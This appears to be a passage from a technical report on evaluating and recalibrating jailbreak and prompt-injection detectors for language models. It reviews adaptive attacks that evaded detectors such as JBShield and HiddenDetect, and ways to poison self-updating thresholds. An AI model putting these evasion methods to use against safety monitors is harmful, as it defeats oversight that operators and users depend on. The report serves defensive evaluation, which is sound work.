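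The small calibration set explains only part of this. With 200 prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered. The false alarms don't seem to be mislabelled attacks, since removing WildChat messages with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

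Recalibrating on ToxicChat messages brought the FPR back towards 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with the FPR measured on held-out ToxicChat messages and detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
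| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK appears to catch 96.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. For these users, the false positive rate at that detection rate is 23.6%.

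At a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 1%, MTK's average detection on Llama-2 fell to 12.5%. No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% on any model, although the area under the ROC curve was as high as 0.96. The measured FPRs at this limit ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, but they are imprecise because they represent only two to ten false alarms in 500 messages.

The averages also hide an opportunity for recalibration. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA family, which adds optimised suffixes to harmful requests, at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Their scores lie in a narrow band just below the threshold, so tightening it slightly would raise detection by almost 89 percentage points and the FPR by about two. This attack set's lack of variety, described earlier, may partly explain the size of the jump. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of the same family, which Tehabsim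 and colleagues class as a stable miss that doesn't depend on small errors in the threshold.

All these attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker would probably lower the detection rates.

### Changing the reference set

Attack examples can also go in MTK's set of malicious reference prompts. Adding them there doesn't retrain the language model, but it changes the scoring function, and with it the scores of benign inputs. This is therefore not recalibration, and its effect can no longer be predicted from stored scores.

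Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. They then reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%.

| Model | SAA detection, before | SAA detection, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
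| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three of the models, SAA detection improved greatly, but the detector missed more attacks from other families. The researchers held the FPR fixed, so reporting only the FPR and SAA detection would hide this loss. As a control, they replaced the SAA examples with ordinary malicious prompts. This barely changed the results on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but on Llama-2 it lowered detection of the other families to 55.5%, so the SAA examples may not be responsible for the drop on that model.

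With the test prompts fixed, randomly redrawing MTK's reference prompts made SAA detection on Mistral vary between 0% and 100%. MTK's released configuration specifies one random seed per model. When Tehabsim and colleagues compared these seeds with about 50 others, the released seed had the highest average area under the ROC curve on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. They don't speculate about the reason, but recommend reporting results over several draws.

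### What a claim of no loss has to show

A credible comparison tests the old and new thresholds on the same benign inputs. For the detector alone, the false positive rate changes by the share of benign inputs that score between the two thresholds. For the whole system, some results can improve while others get worse, and these changes partly cancel out in the average.

Dang and colleagues report such changes for TERM itself, which alters the model's responses instead of raising alarms. Of the 550 benign prompts, the defence made Qwen3-14B answer 9 that it had previously refused and refuse 33 that it had previously answered. The net loss is 24 prompts, or 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 6.6 points. Agents' results can also vary between runs, so comparing completed tasks requires several runs at each threshold.

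Because no finite test can prove that the loss is exactly zero, the developer has to state in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and show that the confidence interval for the loss lies below it. To establish with 95% confidence that a new threshold adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, the developer needs about 3,000 independent benign inputs, none of which scores between the old and new thresholds.

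The benign inputs should include difficult ones, such as questions about security or quotations of attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained injection detectors and tested them on 1,472 difficult benign prompts, of which they wrote 600 and took 872 from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test set but flagged about a third of the public prompts. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this, because an audit of 200 of the difficult prompts found only three that weren't clearly benign. They also tried every threshold on each detector, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts.

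The measured false-alarm rate also depends on where the difficult benign prompts come from. When Shire and Kim added difficult benign examples to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on the prompts they had written but remained common on those from public collections. A defender who tests only on prompts they wrote themselves could therefore miss most of the false alarms.

Difficult prompts also make it harder to define a false positive. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that every dedicated jailbreak detector it tested had an average FPR above 25% on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, and one reached 81.9%. The evaluation labels these requests benign because their content is harmless, but an operator might be willing to block anything written in that form. FPRs on difficult prompts belong in a separate column, since they don't estimate the FPR on ordinary traffic.

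Evaluations also need to break results down by domain and user group. In *PIDS-Bench*, a simple detector based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of benign legal prompts, while its detection rate was unchanged. TERM also affected the model's own abilities unevenly. With the defence in place, Qwen2.5-7B solved 50 fewer of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a statistically significant drop of 3.8 points, but lost only 0.14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

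An overall FPR of 0.33% could mean that a group sending 1% of the messages has a third of them blocked. Finding such a group requires enough data from every group. For example, a test with no false alarms on 50 legal prompts is still compatible with an FPR of almost 6% for lawyers.

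## Attacking the recalibrated detector again

The defender chose the new threshold to catch attacks made against the old one, so a high detection rate on those attacks, or on held-out ones like them, is weak evidence that the new threshold will stop an attacker who searches for ways to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues make the general point in an informal theorem: for any attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defence that stops it. Setting a threshold just below the scores of a known attack may be the easiest way to build such a defence.

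### The protocol

A fair re-attack must keep the defender from adjusting the detector to the results and the attacker from giving up too early.

1. Freeze the detector. This covers the scoring function, the threshold, any preprocessing and the rule that combines repeated checks into an alarm. If the detector uses random numbers, the attacker may know how it draws them but not the draws themselves.

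2. Fix the FPR in advance and measure it on benign inputs. Otherwise the defender can always raise the detection rate by flagging more of everything.

3. Give the attacker the frozen detector, including its threshold, and let them design an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reuse an "adaptive" attack that somebody built for an earlier defence. They argue that no automatic tool can replace work on the particular defence.

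4. Count the best attack per input. If any attack reaches the goal unflagged on an input, that input counts as a success for the attacker. Static attacks count too.

5. Report the attacker's effort, such as queries, computing time and knowledge of the detector, and how the success rate grew with it. If the rate was still rising when the search ended, the search ended too soon.

6. Treat any later change to the detector as a new defence and start again. That includes lowering the threshold to catch the attacks that this test produced.

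The fourth step can greatly change a result. If three attacks each get 20 of 100 injections past a filter, their average success rate is 20%. An attacker who tries all three gets between 20 and 60 past it, depending on how much the three sets overlap.

### How the standard developed

The protocol grew out of repeated failures in research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge. Such attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input affect the output. Seven of the nine defences removed the gradient, randomised it or made it useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but attackers couldn't find them by following the gradient. With better searches,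 Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They also list signs that a search is failing: an attacker with full knowledge does worse than one with less, a larger budget doesn't bring more successes, or random guessing finds examples that a guided search misses. These checks matter because the defender has to show that no attack works, and one working attack is enough to refute the defence.

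By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques. One was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change, on the theory that adversarial images are more sensitive to noise than natural ones. Its designers set the thresholds for a fixed FPR and reported a detection rate of 71%. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attack image until the classifier gave it nearly the same scores as a natural image of another class, and detection fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise while altering the image, detection fell to 0%.

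When the detection rate is below the FPR, the detector flags natural images more often than attacks. Slightly tightening the threshold would probably add false alarms and catch almost no additional attacks. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise did worse against the simpler attack, catching 10% instead of 17%. With more tests and the same total FPR, the threshold on each test has to be looser.

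Another of the thirteen defences had one detector for each class of image and rejected an image if the detector for the classifier's chosen class gave a low score. The designers' adaptive attack had the wrong objective. It first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of detectors for wrong classes in general, although only the detector for the chosen class mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class, steered both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, repeated this for every other wrong class and kept the best result. At an FPR of 5%, this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

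They also treat it as a warning when an adaptive attack does little better than a static one. For a defence that mixes each image with others before classifying it, accuracy was 63% under the static attack and about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence. Nasr and colleagues later found a similar gap in language model defences. They broke twelve recent ones, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

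### JBShield

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that computes two scores from a language model's activations. The toxic score measures how much a prompt resembles harmful requests, and the jailbreak score measures how much it resembles known jailbreaks of a particular kind. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by lowering just one. The two-threshold detector described earlier was harder to evade in this respect, because it raised an alarm when either score was high and an attacker had to keep both low.

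Its designers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even for an attack adapted to the detector, but gave few details of that attack. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own from GCG, a program that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string by swapping one token at a time, for up to 600 steps. The table compares three versions, each run on 100 harmful prompts.

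| What the search tries to lower | Prompts for which it found a string | Share of these with a high toxic score | ASR among these | Successes per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 93% | 6.1% | 6 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 0% | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 0% | 53.4% | 47 |

The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every string in all three rows, so the search got past JBShield by lowering only the toxic score. Derya and Sunar calculate the ASR only over prompts for which the search found a string, which makes the combined attack look slightly better than the one aimed at the toxic score. The two are equal over all 100 prompts. Across five settings, the combined attack averaged 46.2% by their measure and about 43% over all prompts, compared with the reported 0%. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to restore a refusal, but the attack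 still reached 30.7% with that in place.

Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and ran the attack again each time. The ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, with no trend. This is unsurprising, because the calibration examples were ordinary harmless prompts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, so each new sample only gave a new estimate of where ordinary jailbreaks score. The attacker's prompts don't need to score there, since the search uses the current thresholds and lowers the toxic score until the prompt passes. As long as the model still answers harmful requests with toxic scores that low, the attack can still work after recalibration on the same kinds of examples.

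The experiment doesn't test this report's main proposal, because the calibration set included none of the new attack's prompts. It also changed more than the thresholds, because JBShield computes its two scores from the calibration examples too. A defender could try lowering the toxic threshold far enough to catch the new attacks. The number of additional benign prompts flagged would depend on how many already have a high jailbreak score, and the benefit would depend on how much further the attacker can lower the toxic score. The recorded attacks don't show how low the attacker can push that score, because the search stopped as soon as it was below its threshold and the model had stopped refusing.

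### A replacement that its designers tested themselves

Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction linked to refusal, at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. A prompt's suspicion score is its distance from the usual pattern for harmless prompts or the one for plainly harmful prompts, whichever is nearer. A plainly harmful request therefore passes the detector, and the model itself has to refuse it. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of these two kinds of prompt, so calibration needs no attack examples.

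Against the attack that beat JBShield, RTV has an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. This attack was static for RTV because the search had targeted a different detector. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of it. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. It used 13 times as many search steps on average as the attack on JBShield.

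The factor of 13 compares averages that treat failed searches differently. The attack on JBShield averaged 39.6 steps, or 3,960 for 100 prompts. But it failed to find a string for 12 prompts, and if those searches ran to the limit of 600 steps, they alone took 7,200. The average must leave them out, while the figure for RTV includes failures. Counting failures on both sides reduces the factor to about five. An attacker might care more about the number of steps per success, which rises about 32-fold, from roughly 230 to 7,350. Successful searches against RTV took only 181 steps on average, so abandoning long searches sooner would lower that number.

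A better attack might also succeed more often. The search used a weight to balance evading the detector against making the model comply. In a pilot on 20 prompts, the smallest of five weights worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better. The printed objective adds this weight divided by the squared distance from the harmless prompts. Minimising that, as the paper does with its other objectives, would push the prompt away from the harmless ones and make the detector more likely to flag it. The formula may be a misprint, but if the search used it as printed, that would explain why the smallest weight worked best.

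An attacker may not need an adaptive attack. At an FPR of 5%, RTV caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, the automatic rewriting attack described earlier, and 72% of those from AutoDAN. JBShield caught 77% and 97%. The paper doesn't report how many of these prompts drew harmful answers, but if most did, an off-the-shelf static attack would succeed far more often than the best adaptive one. All the tests used one model. Derya and Sunar also leave open whether RTV would withstand an attacker who can change the model's input embeddings directly, a method they note has defeated similar detectors.

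### Four detectors and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced MTK, compares several detectors under one protocol. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts its benign and malicious reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. MTK treats the new prompt as suspicious if these ranks change from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for benign prompts.

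For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect and GradSafe, described in the previous section, along with HSF and SaP. HSF is a small classifier that reads the model's last layer, and SaP flags prompts whose activations fall outside a region it has learned to treat as safe. The researchers set every threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 benign prompts, then attacked each detector with a version of GCG adapted to it. "Undetected success" in the table is the model's compliance rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate.

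| Detector | Llama-2: FPR | Llama-2: detection | Llama-2: undetected success | Vicuna: FPR | Vicuna: detection | Vicuna: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 9% | 4% | 78% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 6% | 0% | 62% | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 4% | 28% | 48% | 7% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 12% | 50% | 4% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 5% | 76% | 17% | 4% | 85% | 13% |

On average, attacks on the four older detectors succeeded undetected 60% of the time on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. In six of the eight cases, the detector flagged attacks less often than benign prompts. A different threshold would help little, as the results for HSF show. On Llama-2, HSF missed 72% of the adaptive attacks, and at a threshold set for the same 5% FPR it flagged 32% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors only by increasing the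 other.

MTK did much better, but the comparison favours it. Its ranks change in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked substitutes for the ranks, for example by pulling a prompt's activations towards the benign references and away from the malicious ones. The attacks on the other four detectors could use the gradients of the scores themselves. Athalye and colleagues would first suspect that the search against MTK was too weak, and an attack that used only MTK's scores, without gradients, would be a natural check.

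Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes with nine weights each on Llama-2 and report a rate for every combination. The highest undetected success rate was 19%. An attacker who ran all 27 combinations on each prompt and kept the best result would do at least that well, and perhaps far better. The reported rates may also be imprecise. They describe 500 attack prompts for the main comparison, but 16 of the 19 detection rates below 100% in this series are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, so many of the tests may have used only 21 prompts. If so, the 76% in the table has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 92%.

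In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK caught about 1% of attacks from the static SAA family on Vicuna at the same FPR. Its 85% detection rate on this model therefore applies to one adapted attack, not to whatever attack someone might choose.

### Repeated rounds

A defender who finds new attacks can recalibrate on them and test again. Whether this process ends depends on how low attacks can score and still work. Suppose benign scores follow N(0,1) and attack scores initially follow N(5,1), so a threshold of 3.72 catches 90% of attacks. In each round, the attacker lowers the mean attack score by 1, and the defender lowers the threshold to restore 90% detection.

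| Round | Mean attack score | Detection before recalibration | New threshold | New FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61% | 2.72 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 3 | 61% | 1.72 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 61% | 0.72 | 24% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | −0.28 | 61% |
| 5 | 0 | 61% | −1.28 | 90% |

In each round, the detection rate falls to 61% and recovers to 90%, so a defender who watches only that rate would miss the detector's failure, which shows up in the FPR column. By the fifth round, attacks have the same score distribution as benign inputs, so a threshold that catches 90% of attacks also refuses 90% of benign inputs. However, if attacks stop working when their mean score falls below 4, the process ends after the first round at an FPR of 0.33%, and recalibration has worked.

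The defender can reach the same end point without going through the rounds by searching for the lowest working scores from the start, as recommended earlier. The defender should also set a maximum FPR before the first round. With a limit of 1%, this defender would stop after one round and look for a different detector.

The threshold can keep falling after it has met its target if the defender recalibrates only on the latest successful attacks. In the earlier example with five injections, a threshold just below 0.58 catches four, which was the target. The only injection that still succeeds is the one that can reach 0.39, so recalibrating on it alone lowers the threshold below 0.39. The target should instead be a share of a fixed list of injections that includes the ones the filter already stops.

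Old attacks should also stay in the calibration set to keep the thresholds from cycling. If the detector uses two scores, a defender who drops old attacks may tighten one threshold and loosen the other to limit false alarms, then do the reverse when the attacker exploits the looser threshold. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

### Thresholds that update themselves

Some systems recalibrate automatically on live traffic. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, describe a malware detector that gives a file a slower, more thorough check when its uncertainty about the file passes a threshold. The system keeps adjusting its thresholds to the attacks it observes and to its workload:

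new threshold = old threshold + η × slope of (robustness − λ × computing overhead)

Here η sets the size of each step and λ the weight on computing cost. An attacker could try to exploit the cost term by flooding the system with files whose classification is uncertain. If the update then raises the threshold, fewer files get the thorough check, and the real malware may be among those that skip it. The paper's threat model concerns attackers who alter individual files, so the reported average ASR of about 34% doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

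Manipulating the data that sets a detector's threshold is a form of poisoning. A threshold at the 99th percentile of recent traffic is particularly easy to poison. Suppose ordinary users' scores follow N(0,1), and an attacker sends harmless messages that quote well-known attacks and all score 6.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Threshold | FPR for other users | Detection of attacks at N(4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
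| None | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 2.57 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 0.9% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Just over 1% | 6 | almost 0 | 2% |

Once the attacker supplies more than 1% of the traffic, the 99th percentile falls among the attacker's own messages, so the attacker can set the threshold to any value.

Leaving flagged messages out of the data creates the opposite problem, even without an attacker. If each update uses only the messages accepted last time, the detector flags the top 1% of those, then the top 1% of the remainder, and so on. After about 70 updates, it rejects half of all benign messages.

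An attacker can also lower the threshold to cause false alarms. Suppose the system sets its threshold to catch 90% of confirmed attacks, whose scores follow N(4,1). The attacker submits decoys that reviewers will label as attacks but that score like ordinary messages. If one in five confirmed attacks is a decoy, the threshold falls from 2.72 to about 0, and the FPR rises from 0.33% to 50%.

Simple precautions make all of this harder. The operator can limit how much any account can contribute to the calibration data and how far the threshold can move in one update. The operator can test a new threshold before it takes effect, using fixed sets of benign inputs and attacks that live traffic can't alter. In a re-attack, the update rule counts as part of the frozen detector, and the attacker should be allowed to send the detector traffic for as long as a real attacker could.

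### What it is worth to raise the attacker's cost

It would be easy to conclude from this record that recalibration is pointless, since a determined attacker nearly always gets through. But many attackers have limited attempts, and some face consequences when they fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds undetected with probability p and triggers an alarm that closes the attacker's account with probability d. Otherwise it fails quietly and the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

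p / (p + d)

If a tighter threshold lowers p from 20% to 5% and raises d from 50% to 80%, this chance falls from 29% to 6%. An attacker with ten accounts would still succeed at least once 45% of the time, down from 97%. Without any penalty, 50 attempts at 5% each succeed at least once 92% of the time, so the tighter threshold only delays the attacker.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the live system. If the attacker can search on a private copy instead, as Derya and Sunar did, alarms and closed accounts have almost no effect, and the search is limited mainly by computing time. A few thousand extra search steps would put off a casual user but not a well-funded group. The owner of the hotel page has no account to lose either, although a booking site that logs injections could remove the hotel.

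Penalties also make false alarms more harmful. At an FPR of 0.33%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 96% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the errors are independent. An operator who closes accounts after a single alarm would lose most regular users. The operator therefore has to wait for several alarms or a human review before imposing a penalty, which gives the attacker more attempts.

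## When the detector itself has to change

Recalibrating the hotel filter fails when the limit on false alarms requires a threshold of at least 0.66 and the limit on missed attacks requires one below 0.60. The operator can sometimes relax a limit. For example, deleting every sentence that scores above 0.60 may be acceptable if that removes only 2% of harmless sentences. If it removes 30%, the filter is unusable at that threshold, and more calibration examples won't help, because moving a threshold only picks another point on the same ROC curve. The developer then has to change how sentences are scored, by retraining the scoring function on attack examples or making the detector measure something new.

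Both usually take more work than moving a threshold, so the defender should rule out simpler explanations first.

1. Compare the thresholds that the two limits require. If some threshold meets both limits and holds up when attacked again, keep the detector.

2. If none does, check the data. Benign examples of the wrong kind, attacks that no longer work or a very small attack family can make the two limits look incompatible when they aren't.

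3. If the conflict remains, train a small classifier on the features that the detector already computes, leaving some attack families out of training. If it separates those families from benign inputs, the features contain the necessary information, and the developer should try retraining.

4. If it doesn't, the detector needs a new measurement.

The third step is only a rough guide, because nobody has attacked the new classifier yet. After either change, the new detector needs its own threshold, test on benign inputs and adaptive attack.

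### Threshold against retraining on one filter

Liu and colleagues tested several thresholds and many retrained versions of the injection filter behind the hotel example. The filter uses an encoder, which they left unchanged, to turn text into 1,024 numbers. It encodes each sentence of a document on its own. It also encodes the user's request together with the document, with and without that sentence, and subtracts one result from the other. A small neural network turns the sentence's encoding and this difference into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained this network on synthetic documents modelled on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks.

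To harden the network, they trained it further to minimise

loss = α × (error on examples with disguised injections) + (1 − α) × (error on the original examples)

With α = 0 the detector stays as it was, and with α = 0.05 the disguised injections get 5% of the weight. The researchers made these injections in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote every injection three times in each of seven styles, without seeing the detector's scores. In the other, they directly altered the numbers that represent an injection, in the direction that makes the network most likely to classify it as harmless. The second method takes less compute, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any possible sentence.

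They tested the filters with AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds and receives only the outcome of each attempt. The tasks came from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with longer tasks and with tools and attack goals that the training examples didn't cover. In the table, the agent is GPT-4o-mini, the retraining uses paraphrases, and "completed" means tasks completed with no attacker present. The rows for thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 show unweighted averages across each benchmark's three suites (groups of related tasks).

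| Filter | AgentDojo: adaptive ASR | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDyn: adaptive ASR | AgentDyn: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Original, threshold 0.75 | 7.5% | 59.2% | 10.3% | 23.3% |
| Original, threshold 0.5 (default) | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| Original, threshold 0.25 | 7.3% | 59.6% | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| Retrained, α = 0.005 | 6.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
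| Retrained, α = 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| Retrained, α = 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Retrained, α = 0.1 | 0.0% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the threshold made almost no difference. As the threshold falls, the percentages correspond to 27, 29 and 26 successful attacks out of 389, and to 34, 33 and 34 completed tasks out of 57. Few sentences can have scored between 0.25 and 0.75, which is common because training of this kind pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. Most injections that got through probably scored well below 0.25.

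Retraining reduced adaptive ASR on AgentDojo far more than any of the three thresholds did. With α = 0.01, ASR fell by about half, and with α = 0.05 no attack succeeded. On AgentDyn, α = 0.01 gave about the same ASR as the tightest threshold, but the agent completed 26% of tasks instead of 18%. With α = 0.05, it completed only two tasks in 60, so the low ASR in that row is of little value.

These results don't show how much lowering the threshold could have helped. Liu and colleagues tried only three thresholds on the original detector, all in a range where it gives few scores, so they covered very little of its ROC curve. A threshold of 0.01 might have stopped many more attacks, with an unknown effect on the FPR. The retrained detectors ran at the default threshold of 0.5. Giving disguised injections more weight can raise the scores of all sentences that resemble instructions, including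 harmless ones, which would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold. To show that retraining improved the ranking, the researchers would need to compare the detectors' ROC curves, or at least their detection rates at the same FPR.

The two kinds of disguised injection gave similar results at low weights but diverged at higher ones. With α = 0.01, when the detector was trained on altered numbers, 4.2% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded and the agent completed 49.4% of tasks. With α = 0.1, the detector trained on altered numbers still let the agent complete 44.0% of tasks, compared with 24.6% for the one trained on paraphrases, but it let 1.9% of attacks succeed.

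Retraining also took little compute in this case. The researchers trained only the small network, for three passes over the data, and any graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory would have been enough. Most of the work is in generating the attack examples, which a defender also needs for recalibration. Recalibration therefore has little practical advantage for a developer with a detector like this one, although a customer who sees only the scores can't retrain the detector.

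### How much of the difference is noise

Task completion should fall or stay level as the threshold drops, but on AgentDyn it rose from 14 of 60 tasks to 22 and then fell to 11. Each suite has only 20 tasks without an attacker, so one task changes a suite's completion rate by five percentage points.

Random variation in training doesn't fully explain the peak. Liu and colleagues trained the original detector with four random seeds, and at the default threshold completion on AgentDyn averaged 36.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Yet a detector retrained with α = 0.001, which should behave almost like the original, gave only 27.8%. Retraining with α = 0.01 therefore lowers completion on AgentDyn by more than 10 points if the baseline is 36.7%, but by less than two if it is 27.8%.

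The drop in completion rate on AgentDojo is uncertain for a different reason. The rate fell from 57.6% to 50.5% with α = 0.01, but the original detector's average has a 95% interval of ±7.7 points, so the true drop could be anything from zero to about 15 points. The fall in ASR is much clearer, from 8.0% ± 1.7 to 3.8% ± 0.5. The retrained detectors seem more stable than the original, with identical completion rates for all three seeds at α = 0.01. However, they all started from the same trained network, so their spread leaves out the variation between original detectors.

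The ASR of 0% also comes from few independent attacks. The 389 cases combine 57 user tasks with 21 attack goals, and AutoDojo rewrites the injection for each goal. If the goals are the independent units, an attacker who achieves up to 13% of such goals could still plausibly fail on all 21. A search longer than six rounds might also find injections that this one missed.

High α had similar effects with the other two agent models, Gemini-Flash-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Retraining with α = 0.05 reduced adaptive ASR on AgentDojo to zero for both, but cut completion on AgentDyn to 3.3% and 5.0%, respectively. The threshold results were again erratic. With Gemini on AgentDyn, ASR was 14.5% at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.0% at 0.5, although the lower threshold is stricter and should stop more attacks. With Qwen on AgentDyn, loosening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 raised completion from 31.7% to 48.3%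 and ASR only from 23.4% to 25.1%. If a larger test confirms this, many operators would prefer the looser setting.

### Different costs in different domains

The averages combine suites where retraining does no harm with suites where it disables the agent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with paraphrases, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Suite | ASR, original | ASR, α = 0.01 | ASR, α = 0.05 | Completed, original | Completed, α = 0.01 | Completed, α = 0.05 |
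|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 56% | 50% | 56% |
| Slack | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 67% | 71% | 57% |
| Travel | 4.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| GitHub | 8.3% | 8.0% | 4.3% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Shopping | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Daily life | 14.0% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 40% | 33% | 5% |

For a banking agent, α = 0.05 stopped every attack with no measurable loss in task completion. For a travel agent, the same detector blocked about three quarters of the tasks the agent could complete before. On GitHub, α = 0.01 lowered task completion by ten points and barely changed the attack success rate.

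The training data was modelled on the first three suites, which may explain why two of them did relatively well. The third, travel, did badly, perhaps because its documents contain more text that reads like an instruction. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each domain, using a validation set that resembles the deployment's own tasks, and leave automating that choice to later work. A developer who picked the best α for each suite from the table above would be tuning on the test set and could expect worse results in practice.

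### Retraining a separate detector

For image classifiers, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, proposed RADAR, a method that retrains only the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector is a second neural network that classifies each image as clean or tampered with. They first trained it on clean images and on images from PGD, a standard attack that follows the classifier's gradient in small steps while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit. They then trained it further on clean images and on new images that an attack had optimised against both networks.

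An attack on two networks can get stuck when a change that fools one makes the other harder to fool. Lapid and colleagues used two existing attacks that deal with this. At each step, SPGD targets only the network it hasn't fooled yet. OPGD removes the part of each step that would undo its progress against the other network. They trained with OPGD and tested with both attacks.

The table shows averages over six network designs, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

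| | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | SVHN, before | SVHN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, static PGD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC, adaptive OPGD | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| ASR of OPGD at an FPR of 5% | 84% | 1.5% | 98% | 0% |

An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. An AUC near 0 means almost every attack image got a lower suspicion score than almost every clean image. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also flag nearly all clean images, so lowering the threshold can't fix the original SVHN detectors.

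### What RADAR's clean accuracy leaves out

Lapid and colleagues say that RADAR doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy because it leaves the classifier unmodified. But their clean accuracy figures, from before and after the detector is retrained, measure only the classifier. The VGG-11 classifier labels 92.40% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 93.96% of clean SVHN images correctly, and these figures would be the same even if the detector flagged every clean image.

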